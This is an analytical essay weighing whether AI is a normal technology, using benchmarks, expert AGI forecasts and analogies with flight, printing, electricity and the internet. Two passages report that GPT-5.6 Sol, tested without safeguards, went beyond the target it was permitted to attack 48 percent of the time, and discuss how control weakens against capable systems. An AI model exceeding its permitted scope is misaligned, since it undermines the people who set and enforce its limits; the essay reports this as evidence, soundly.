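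The scientific result measures recall more than the ability to do science, as the group acknowledges. On one chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43 percent and the best AI model scored 81 percent, but this does not show that the model was nearly twice as good a chemist. The other placements are uncertain. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score, and in four of ten runs the statistical model placed the human groups differently, mostly on practical tasks. In those runs, the best AI models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

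Reliability is uneven too. Under Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, an agent's 80 percent horizon is about 0.32 times its 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5), so an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about five. An employer who says someone can do a job usually means they succeed well over 80 percent of the time.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, thinks feedback explains much of why AI has succeeded in some fields and not others. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he observes that AI has transformed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which offer plenty of data, quick results and clear right answers. But curing cancer requires experiments on living things that take years to respond. He expects intelligence to help less with the remaining problems.

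His argument combines two effects of slow feedback. Slow feedback makes a skill harder to train, which limits the generality of AI. It also delays anyone who already has the skill, including the best human oncologist, so slow progress on cancer would not show that a model lacked general intelligence. The third premise depends on whether skills learned where feedback is quick carry over to areas where it is slow. Cotra and Narayanan disagree about this in their discussion of speed limits. Narayanan expects AI to learn how to handle unusual cases largely by doing real work inside organisations. Cotra asks whether more capable systems might transfer what they learned in fields with abundant data.

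As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that AI can do a wide range of tasks when the task can be put into text and the answer checked. The evidence that it learns efficiently is recent and comes mostly from games. Neither body of evidence shows that AI could take over most jobs.

### Whether a threshold would matter

The scores haven't persuaded several well-known sceptics, for different reasons. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text lacks the understanding of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. A high score on screen-based games doesn't refute that argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September that Astra is AGI, as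 Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). His claim concerns one model, so it could be true even if language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the label would matter even if a system qualified as AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because nobody could mistake an explosion and the effect on the war was immediate. They think AGI's arrival would be less obvious and its effects would have to wait for adoption, so an announcement that it had arrived would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They make an exception for recursive self-improvement and want early warning systems for it, but they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it.

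This is a good argument against waiting for general intelligence to arrive on a particular day, but it doesn't show that the gains are narrow, because abilities can become general gradually.

They also separate capability, which is what a system can do on a given task, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings and depends on the access that people give it. In one respect, this distinction makes control sound easier than it has been. Access depends partly on what people intend and partly on how well they can enforce it, which becomes harder against a more capable system. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards, 48 percent of the time the model went beyond the target it had permission to attack.

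In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor also object to talk of superintelligence, because they think intelligence is not well defined, especially across species, and cannot be measured on one scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 parody that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. There is no agreed answer to whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, since size could mean height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both.

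The reply succeeds against the claim that "superintelligence" has no meaning. A system that was better than people at every mental skill would rank higher however the skills were weighted. But today's models are better than people at some skills and worse at others, so the ranking depends on the weights, and it is misleading to say that AI has or has not passed human intelligence. The parody also shows only that a superintelligent system is conceivable, not that scaling can build one.

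### What experts expect

For a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. About three-quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its expert panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median estimate of an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, is 2047.

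The two surveys are compatible, because someone who thinks current approaches will fail can still expect researchers to find better ones by 2050. The AAAI's respondents also answered before most of the results described here. They may have disagreed about what "current approaches" include, for example whether reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning counts as more scaling or as a new idea.

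The institute's dates assume that agreement comes this century. Given the 20 percent chance that it does not, the year by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving is somewhat after 2050. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The definition of AGI used in forecasts of around 2050 also makes the date later, because it requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that did so in nearly all of them but failed at a few would not qualify, though it could already have changed most office work. AI could therefore have very large economic effects long before 2050 even if these forecasts are right.

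## Flight and the printing press as guides to AI

Most people who want to foresee AI's effects begin with an earlier technology, such as printing or aviation. They notice some ways in which AI resembles it and infer a further resemblance. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy. Nobody has found a general rule that separates good arguments of this kind from bad ones, and counting similarities does not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the problem by comparing swans of the same colour with lines of the same length. Two swans that match a third in colour also match each other, and the same is true of lines and length. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too.

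In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test for arguments by analogy. The two cases must share observable properties, and in the familiar case those properties must be causally connected to the outcome predicted for the new one. The new case also must not lack anything essential to that outcome.

According to the encyclopedia, the causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between these similarities and the attraction. But he also proposed an experiment to test his prediction. Nobody can run an experiment on the AI of 2040, so a forecaster without a causal account has much less to go on than Franklin did.

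Printing and AI both make text cheap to produce. Printing caused a flood of pamphlets, so it is reasonable to expect a flood of AI-written text. It is less reasonable to infer that AI will take a century to change society because printing did, since some causes of that delay, such as expensive paper and low literacy, hardly affect AI. The inference holds only if other causes remain. Advocates of the same-class view say that institutions still take a long time to reorganize their work.

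Many popular writers compare AI to earlier technologies without saying which property the comparison depends on. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) borrows from a podcaster the idea that we are living through many "Gutenberg presses" at once, and counts 19 of them, including gene editing, drones and blockchain. Used this broadly, the phrase means little more than "important technology".

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, call such comparisons "gestalt analogies" because they convey the size of a change without isolating what is similar. They ask anyone making a comparison to specify where in human activity the technology acts, its organising principle, and the mechanism that carries out that principle. The place matters because the telegraph, for example, sped up news reports but made new kinds of speculation possible in commodity markets. "AI is like the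 telegraph" therefore implies different things for newspapers and for grain traders.

Qadri and colleagues also distinguish structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and choices. Printing made it possible to produce thousands of identical copies, but the split in the Catholic Church also required translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect reformers. A forecaster can expect a structural consequence wherever the mechanism recurs, but a contingent one only where the institutions are similar too. Qadri and colleagues accept that the boundary is disputable. Even identical copies did not follow automatically from printing, since early printers often corrected a page partway through a run and sold both versions.

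Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, separates predictive analogies from conceptual ones, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, shows how useful the conceptual kind can be. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that many of their uses of the analogy did not depend on close similarity. Nuclear history supplied terms for describing rivalry between states and examples of policies that failed. It also made ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments had seriously considered placing atomic energy under international control after 1945. Even finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is informative. But these uses do not help forecast how quickly AI will change the economy, which requires the stricter test.

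Forecasters also need to justify their choice of precedent. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) calls it somewhat odd to consult history about a radical innovation, which by definition has no precedent, but thinks it worth doing with a wide enough view. He accepts the popular comparison with electrification, whose benefits came late. He would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and to the boom from information technology, which faded after about ten years. Someone forecasting from electrification alone will expect a large reward after a delay, rather than the brief one that information technology alone would suggest.

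### Whether people choose analogies for comfort

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) complains instead that people facing an uncertain future turn to stories from the past that end reassuringly, such as the defeat of fascism or the superpowers' management of the nuclear arms race. These stories also tend to leave out the worst parts, so people talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. He worries that people underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

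Tooze's examples are political and military, but the charge could also apply to comparisons with printing or flight. Schlott, for instance, uses history to reassure readers who find AI frightening. This motive does not make the conclusion false, and technology may well have made lives better on the whole. But anyone who searches the past for comfort will pick the episodes that turned out well, which are a biased sample.

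One remedy is to consider the whole episode. Daily Maverick says the printing press helped bring about both the Scientific Revolution and more than a century of religious wars. Someone in 1550 who knew that printing would turn out well for later generations of Europeans would still have had good reason to be afraid. Some well-known comparisons are not comforting. In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, which farmers stopped needing once they had tractors.

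Tooze's case against the Manhattan Project comparison is stronger than his general charge because it identifies a difference that affects a particular outcome. Private investors have put enormous sums into AI, whereas ending the Manhattan Project, as a colleague of his pointed out, would not have caused a stock market crash. The history of the bomb is therefore a poor guide to how easily a government could halt AI development. His argument applies Hesse's third requirement, which takes considerable historical knowledge, and it counts against careless comparisons more than against comparison in general.

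### Langley's enlarged model

Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, made an early attempt at piloted flight by scaling up. After successfully flying unpiloted models, one of them powered by steam, he built a full-sized version to carry a person. He had $50,000 from the government, more funding than the Wright brothers had, and an engine four times as powerful as theirs, according to Mukunda's column in The Korea Times. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

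Enlarging an aircraft increases its weight faster than its wing area. If a builder makes every dimension four times as long, the wings have 4² = 16 times the area, but the aircraft has 4³ = 64 times the volume and, if the materials are the same, 64 times the weight. Each square metre of wing then has to carry four times as much, and a frame that was strong enough for the model may break. Langley blamed his launching gear for the failure of his full-size aircraft, though structural weaknesses probably contributed.

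The Wrights worked on control before power. As bicycle makers, they knew that an unstable machine could stay upright if its rider kept correcting it, whereas Langley had tried to build an aircraft that was stable by itself. They practised on gliders and tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda concludes that intelligence achieves most where feedback is fast.

AI developers have scaling laws to guide them, while Langley went from a small model to a large aircraft with little evidence of what would change, so his failure is a weak argument against expecting scaling to produce general intelligence. Still, his engine was excellent, and more power would not have helped him, because the problem was something he had not measured properly. Similarly, an AI model's loss could fall while the model remains unreliable, and scaling laws do not measure reliability.

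### Seventy years of faster aircraft

Aircraft speeds rose for decades after the first powered flight. The Wright Flyer had an airspeed of about 48 kilometres an hour in 1903. In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, set a record of 3,530 kilometres an hour. That was about 73 times as fast, so speed had doubled every twelve years on average. Half a century later, no crewed jet had officially beaten that record.

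| Year | Aircraft | Speed (km/h) | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 48 | |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | 204 | 16% |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | 709 | 6% |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | 1,822 | 4% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 3,530 | 3% |

Rocket planes have gone faster (the X-15 reached about 7,270 kilometres an hour in 1967), but including them would not change the pattern much, since their record is even older. The slowdown had begun long before the plateau. The yearly gain in kilometres an hour kept rising, which could easily look like acceleration, but the percentage gain fell in every period.

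The reason for the slowdown is partly physical. The drag on an aircraft is

D = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the speed, *S* is the wing area and *C* is a coefficient that depends mostly on the aircraft's shape. Power is force multiplied by speed, so the power needed to overcome the drag is

P = ½ρv³SC

Doubling the speed in the same air therefore takes eight times the power. (The drag that comes from producing lift behaves differently, but it matters less at high speed.) By this rule alone, flying 73 times as fast as the Wrights would take nearly 400,000 times the power. The SR-71 needed far less because it flew at an altitude of about 25 kilometres, where the air is roughly a thirtieth as dense as at sea level. Better methods greatly reduced the power needed, much as better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given result.

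A cube law does not itself cause a plateau. If engine power had kept growing exponentially, speed would have too, only more slowly. AI's scaling laws also require large increases in input for each gain, and AI has kept improving because developers have supplied them. Aircraft engine power never grew nearly as fast as AI's inputs have. The Wrights' 1903 engine produced about 12 horsepower. If engine power had then grown fivefold each year, as training compute has recently, an aircraft engine in 1915 would have produced more power than all the generating stations in the United States can today.

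Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier than spy planes did. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at around 900 kilometres an hour, a bit over 80 percent of the speed of sound. The Boeing 787, which is half a century newer, cruises at about the same speed. Closer to the speed of sound, shock waves form around the aircraft and the drag coefficient rises sharply.

Engineers knew how to go faster, and from 1976 to 2003 Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound. But at that speed it produced about seven times as much lift as drag, compared with about seventeen times for a large subsonic airliner. It burned roughly as much fuel on an Atlantic crossing as a Boeing 747, which held about four times as many people. Its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. The British and French governments paid to develop it, and only two airlines operated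 it regularly. It saved each passenger three or four hours, but few people would pay what that cost.

Flight therefore suggests that a measure of AI progress that has risen steeply for decades may stop rising when the next improvement costs more than buyers think it is worth, even though that improvement is physically possible. Aviation's effects continued after speeds stopped rising. As flying became cheaper and safer, the number of airline passengers grew from about 300 million in 1970 to more than 4 billion in 2019. If AI followed this path, the best models would eventually improve only slowly, while cheaper ones spread through the economy for decades.

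This history gives the same-class view some support, but the different-class view has good replies. An aircraft provides one service, and a faster one can save at most the time the journey takes. A better AI model might find a drug or write a program that no earlier model could, so the value of further improvement may not run out as it does with aircraft speed. It might run out for many ordinary tasks, since a company that only wants its invoices sorted has no use for a model that can do research mathematics.

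The other reply is that AI contributes to AI research, whereas aircraft take no part in designing aircraft. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that its engineers merge. If this help makes each improvement cheaper to find, the costs that stopped progress in airliners may never stop progress in AI.

Computer chips fall between aircraft and AI, since engineers design new chips on computers that run on older ones. Mukunda's column in The Korea Times cites research by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that the research staff needed to double a chip's density has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. A technology that helps design its successors can therefore still take more and more research effort to improve, unless its contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. The history of aviation cannot show whether AI's contribution will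 grow that fast, because aircraft did not help design later aircraft.

### Sudden jumps

Technological progress can also jump ahead of its trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, searched for such jumps and measured each by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level. It found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, and the first nuclear weapons.

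The transatlantic flight shows that a technological jump may change little at first. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, when the fastest liners took more than four days. But they flew a converted bomber with no room for passengers and landed nose down in an Irish bog. Airlines did not offer regular transatlantic passenger flights by aeroplane until 1939. First versions are often this limited because their builders concentrate on the one thing that has to work and give up nearly everything else.

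Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since the United States used one in war three weeks after the first test. The materials were too scarce for the engineers to start with a crude and useless version. Mukunda's column cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and 4 percent on the Los Alamos laboratory. Wartime secrecy and urgency also pushed the engineers to build something usable the first time.

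Ten large jumps in the history of technology show that progress is not always gradual, but they do little to help estimate the chance of a jump in AI just as it approaches general intelligence. Progress can also look sudden on one measure and smooth on another. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 leapt within six months of 2026, while Epoch AI's index of capabilities had been rising steadily. The view that AI is a different class of technology does not depend on a jump. For that view, the bomb's ownership matters more than its suddenness, because a single government built it for its own use and did not have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.

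### What printing did, and where it shows

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden, in *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), estimated that Western Europe produced about 5 million manuscripts in the fifteenth century. They estimated that it printed about 12.6 million books between 1454 and 1500, 79 million in the next fifty years, and 628 million in the second half of the eighteenth century. Daily Maverick gives perhaps 20 million for the years to 1500. The figures differ because nobody recorded the totals, so historians multiply the number of known editions by a guess at how many copies printers made of each.

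By Buringh and van Zanden's estimates, book output doubled about every two decades at first and about every fifty years on average over the three centuries. This was fast for its time, but AI training compute doubles about every five months. The comparison is imperfect because books are an output and compute is an input, though it still shows that printing offers no precedent for such rapid growth in inputs.

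The price of books fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Yet Gutenberg, his apprentices and the bank that foreclosed on him all went bankrupt, as the historian Ada Palmer recounts in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*. Paper was expensive, and a printer had to pay for a whole batch of books before selling any of them. An invention can therefore transform a continent while ruining its first investors, so a crash in AI shares would not by itself show that AI is unimportant.

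The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment*, a newsletter essay, compares printing with the present and says that AI has removed the bottleneck of human labour in producing text, code and images. Printing similarly removed the bottleneck in copying, but someone still had to write the book, finance the paper and find enough readers. AI removes more of the work because it also drafts the text. Checking that text still takes time, and people have no more time to read than before.

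#### Dittmar's cities

Economists had looked for an effect of printing on national incomes and productivity and found no evidence of one. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar looked at cities instead. He compared European cities where printers set up a press in the late 1400s with otherwise similar cities where they did not. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with an early press grew 60 percent faster. If a city without one grew by 30 percent over the century, a similar city with one would have grown by 48 percent.

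Dittmar found that cities with presses had not been growing faster before they got them, which is evidence against the possibility that printers chose cities that were about to prosper. He also used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affected whether the city got a press but should not otherwise have affected its growth. Casting type was hard to learn without training from someone who knew how, so printing spread outwards from Mainz as printers moved. Nearer cities tended to get presses sooner, largely regardless of their prospects. The estimates based on distance also supported the conclusion that presses helped cities grow. They assume that closeness to Mainz did not help cities grow in some other way, which nobody can prove.

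Dittmar's result is compatible with the absence of a visible effect in national figures. Books were a small part of the economy, and a city can grow because merchants and scholars move there from elsewhere, which adds nothing to the total. Measures of income also count a cheaper book as only a small saving, even if its reader learned bookkeeping from it and ran a better business. A technology can therefore matter a great deal for a century without an obvious effect on economic growth, so GDP may not settle the argument about AI, though some people on both sides expect it to.

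It is less clear that AI will favour particular cities in the same way. A local press was an advantage partly because books were heavy and expensive to transport, so they were cheapest in the city that printed them. People can use a language model almost anywhere with an internet connection, so this cause of local advantage is largely missing, and the comparison fails Hesse's test on this point. Economists could still use Dittmar's method to compare otherwise similar firms or occupations that began using AI at different times, and they might find large effects there well before those effects appeared in national figures.

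#### When the clock starts

In an essay published by Microsoft (2023), Palmer stresses that printing changed society in stages. Bulky Bibles came first, pocket-sized books about forty years later, and networks of pamphleteers and news riders about twenty years after that. In 1517, London printers had Luther's Ninety-Five Theses in print seventeen days after he released them in Wittenberg. People alive then could remember when a scribe took six months to make one book.

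Palmer also thinks it is a mistake to treat generative AI as a new revolution. In an interview that Raven quotes in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, she describes the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI as stages of a single computer revolution. If she is right, Gutenberg's press should be compared with the early computer, and ChatGPT with the pamphlet.

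Luther's pamphlets spread in weeks because the presses, paper suppliers and trade routes were already in place. AI has likewise arrived after the phones, networks and cloud computing it needs, so the seventy years since the first commercial computers may already include much of the usual delay before a technology spreads. This parallel appears to support the same-class view because it puts AI in a familiar sequence, but it weakens one of that view's favourite predictions, that AI will spread slowly.

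### Large models as a cultural technology

Farrell and colleagues make the most developed case for comparing AI with print. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they argue that large models are a "cultural and social technology". A cultural technology, such as writing, print or internet search, lets people use what others have learned. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, condenses more information than anyone could grasp into something simple enough to act on. For example, a buyer can learn from the price of tin that it is scarce without knowing why.

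On their account, a large model does both. Training condenses an enormous body of human writing into a statistical summary, and a user can then have the model rearrange that summary into a poem or a plain explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with millions of earlier letter writers, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues think that large models, unlike people, cannot act on a changing world, revise their beliefs when the evidence goes against them, or invent new goals. They also think the models make things up because they have no conception of truth and falsity. They argue that more compute and data will not change this.

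Farrell and colleagues think that comparing AI to print, markets and bureaucracies makes its potential impact look larger, because those were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The comparison also raises different questions, such as whether AI will make culture more uniform, and how the people who produce information will fare against the companies that distribute it. Writers and publishers have always needed each other while disagreeing about money, but a few companies that own the models might be able to keep more of the benefit than publishers ever did.

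In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell applies this view to the dispute between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology", and sides with neither. He suggests that something like the "singularity", the runaway change some writers expect from AI, began with the Industrial Revolution and is still going on. New technologies take hold slowly because they require social changes, and people fight over what those changes should be and who should benefit. This gives the same-class view a better explanation of delay than a list of bottlenecks does, though it also makes past technology look far less normal.

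#### A press neither writes nor acts

An obvious objection to the comparison with the printing press is that a press prints only what somebody has already written. Qadri and colleagues describe a similar difference between an index, which points to a source, and a language model, which generates an answer. The Korea Times reported OpenAI's claim that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids, in 88 hours. If the proof is correct, it is hard to describe as access to information that other people had already gathered, though it certainly drew on their mathematics.

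Training has also moved away from learning from text alone, the method that best fits the comparison with print because it produces a fairly literal summary of human writing. Models now also learn by reinforcement, from whether a program they write runs or a checker accepts their proof, which gives them information that was not in the text. In programming and mathematics, this training rewards something close to truth. Farrell and colleagues' claim that such systems only sample and generate text was easier to defend in early 2025 than in late 2026.

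AI also differs from the printing press because it can act. People now give AI agents a goal and access to computers, and the agents choose the intermediate steps. Some of those steps are unwelcome. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted target when it was tested without its safeguards.

Farrell and colleagues have an answer to this, because they also compare AI to markets and bureaucracies. Markets crash and bureaucracies turn people away without anyone intending it, so a social technology can do harm that looks like the work of an agent. This is a fair point about harm, but it is less convincing about replacement, since a market is made up of people who buy and sell, and a bureaucracy of people who process forms. AI agents could take over those positions too, and a market of AI traders would no longer coordinate human decisions.

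The 2025 article also says that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having the capacities of an intelligent agent, although it describes all such systems as "very far" from having them. Farrell and Shalizi restated the cultural-technology view in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This is accurate if it means that a text predictor has no motives of its own. But developers can build an agent around one, and an agent does not need its own motives to do a person's job. The cultural-technology view therefore describes well where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting what developers will build with the model.

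The most practical lesson of the printing press concerns institutions. Farrell and colleagues point out that editors, peer review and libel laws tempered the effects of print, but took long effort to establish. Those institutions depend on knowing who wrote and published a text. Qadri and colleagues argue that a language model blends its sources together before it produces an answer, so adding citations afterwards does not restore the link between a claim and its origin. Even a system that looks up documents first gives the user a rewritten version. Qadri and colleagues recommend keeping catalogues and other indexed sources alongside the models, and in some settings limiting a model to summarising documents that people can check. The company that runs a model is still easy to identify, however, so courts could hold it responsible much as they do a publisher.

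Applied to each of these precedents, the test leaves the following.

| Precedent | Property shared with AI | Property not shared | Prediction that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langley's enlarged model | Someone takes a design that works and makes it bigger | AI developers can measure a trend across many sizes first | Gains in a measured quality can hide a weakness in another, such as reliability |
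| Aircraft speed | Each further gain takes much more input | Aircraft provide one service and do not help to design aircraft | Buyers may stop paying for better models before progress reaches a physical limit, while use keeps growing |
| The first non-stop Atlantic flight | A record can leap far ahead of the trend | AI reaches users through devices they already own | A record does not mean that practical effects will follow soon |
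| The atomic bomb | The developer can use the technology itself | The bomb had one purpose and a government owner | Effects can come quickly where the developer is also the main user |
| The printing press | Producing text becomes much cheaper | A press copies what people write, and early books were costly to transport | Effects may appear in particular trades long before national figures show them, and institutions for judging what to trust will take sustained effort |
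| Markets and bureaucracies | They condense what many people know into something usable | People make the decisions inside them | AI will shift power between those who produce information and those who distribute it |

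## The internet, electricity and the speed at which AI spreads

Writers who put AI in the same class as earlier technologies and predict that it will spread slowly rely mostly on the example of electricity. Edison was selling current in Manhattan by 1882. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes figures from the economic historian Paul David showing that in 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines. David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) tried to explain why measured productivity had hardly grown despite the arrival of microelectronics, lasers and fibre optics. An observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity, but it would no longer have been true by 1920.

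Existing factories were the main obstacle to electrification. History News Network describes steam factories built on many floors around one huge engine, with drive belts that all ran at the same speed. Separate electric motors for each machine made this layout unnecessary, but it often made sense for a manufacturer that had already paid for a sound building and a working steam engine to keep them until they wore out. The early adopters were mostly fast-growing industries that needed new plants anyway. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design an electric factory. By David's account, electricity drove slightly more than half of factory machinery in the early 1920s, when productivity in American manufacturing took off. The new factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour, according to David and Wright.

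Electricity spread slowly partly because old equipment lasted and partly because few people knew how to reorganise work around it. Not knowing how to reorganise clearly slows AI too, but long-lasting equipment is much less of an obstacle. A law firm can try a language model without scrapping any machinery, and can cancel the subscription the next month. However, the firm's hourly billing and professional insurance assume that people do the drafting, and these arrangements may be as hard to replace as a building.

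Sceptics have argued that the spread of computers had little in common with that of electricity. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later defence of David's thesis, answers them with further historical evidence. But Ristuccia and Solomou found no general productivity boost from electricity across five industrial countries, which is a harder problem for forecasters. The American productivity surge of the 1920s may show what happens when reorganisation goes well. If so, nobody can count on a similar gain from AI just by waiting.

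### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added an explanation based on how statisticians measure productivity, in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around a new technology. Output drops to 90, and measured productivity falls 10 percent. But the ten workers were also producing a better way of working, which official figures mostly don't count as output.

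If the redesign later lets the 100 workers make 115 units, measured productivity rises 28 percent from its low point. That overstates the improvement, because the figures also omit the redesign as an asset the firm now uses. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape. The three economists estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017.

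There is some evidence of the dip with AI. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* cites Massachusetts Institute of Technology research in which manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive at first and gained later. However, a firm that spent a year on a useless redesign would show the same dip. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak figures should say when they expect productivity to rise, because otherwise no figure could count as evidence against their explanation.

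### What happened with the internet

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies and the US government repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked it in 1998 and found that traffic had grown at about that rate in 1995 and 1996, but had since been doubling about once a year. Over four years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 25,000-fold, compared with 16-fold if it doubles every year.

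Companies laid fibre-optic cable on the assumption that internet traffic would keep growing as fast as it had in two exceptional years. Traffic doubled every year instead, which was extremely fast but far slower than investors had expected. Meanwhile, engineers were learning to send many colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied what each cable could carry. By 2002 most of the fibre was unused, the price of long-distance capacity had collapsed, and two of the biggest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, were bankrupt (WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud). Online video and cloud computing eventually filled many of the cables. AI companies are in a different position in 2026, since the rent for AI chips has been rising, which suggests that few are idle. If demand did disappoint, though, unused chips would lose their value much faster than unused fibre did.

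The internet's effect on productivity is harder to isolate. American output per hour grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, by nearly 3 percent from 1995 to 2004, and by roughly 1.5 percent again over the next fifteen years. The nine years of faster growth left output per hour about 13 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. But the boom began the year the internet opened to commercial traffic, too early for the internet to have caused most of it. Much of the gain came from the makers of chips and computers, and from shops and wholesalers that had spent years reorganising around computers. The boom ended while the internet was still spreading, before most people had a smartphone. A steep adoption curve for AI would therefore be little help in predicting when productivity will rise, or for how long.

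### AI on the same clock

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares AI with earlier technologies by dating each one's breakthrough, first usable product and the product that became the mass standard. It counts years of use from the first usable product.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard | Use at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and power station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | | A tenth of factory power after 8 years |
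| Personal computer | Microprocessor, 1971 | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 | 25% of workers after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | | Commercial internet, 1995 | | 16% after 2 years, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | AlexNet, an image-recognition network, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

AI and the PC both took about six years to get from breakthrough to product and about four more to reach a mass standard, so the exponential growth in AI's inputs has not shortened these early stages. AI's use at work is roughly level with the internet's at the same age, and nine years ahead of the PC's.

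How fast AI seems to have spread depends on the starting date. GPT-2 was a research model that could continue a passage of text, and hardly anyone used it for work. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) started instead from the IBM PC, the commercial internet and ChatGPT. From those starting points, the PC took twelve years to reach 46 percent of workers, the internet took six to reach 42 percent, and AI took about three and a half to reach 45 percent. AI has spread at least as fast as the internet on either count. But a PC was expensive, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot free. The low price is one reason for AI's fast adoption, but it also means that someone who adopts AI has committed very little to it.

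Counts of users don't measure how much each person uses AI. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, but a person who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as one who works with ChatGPT all day.

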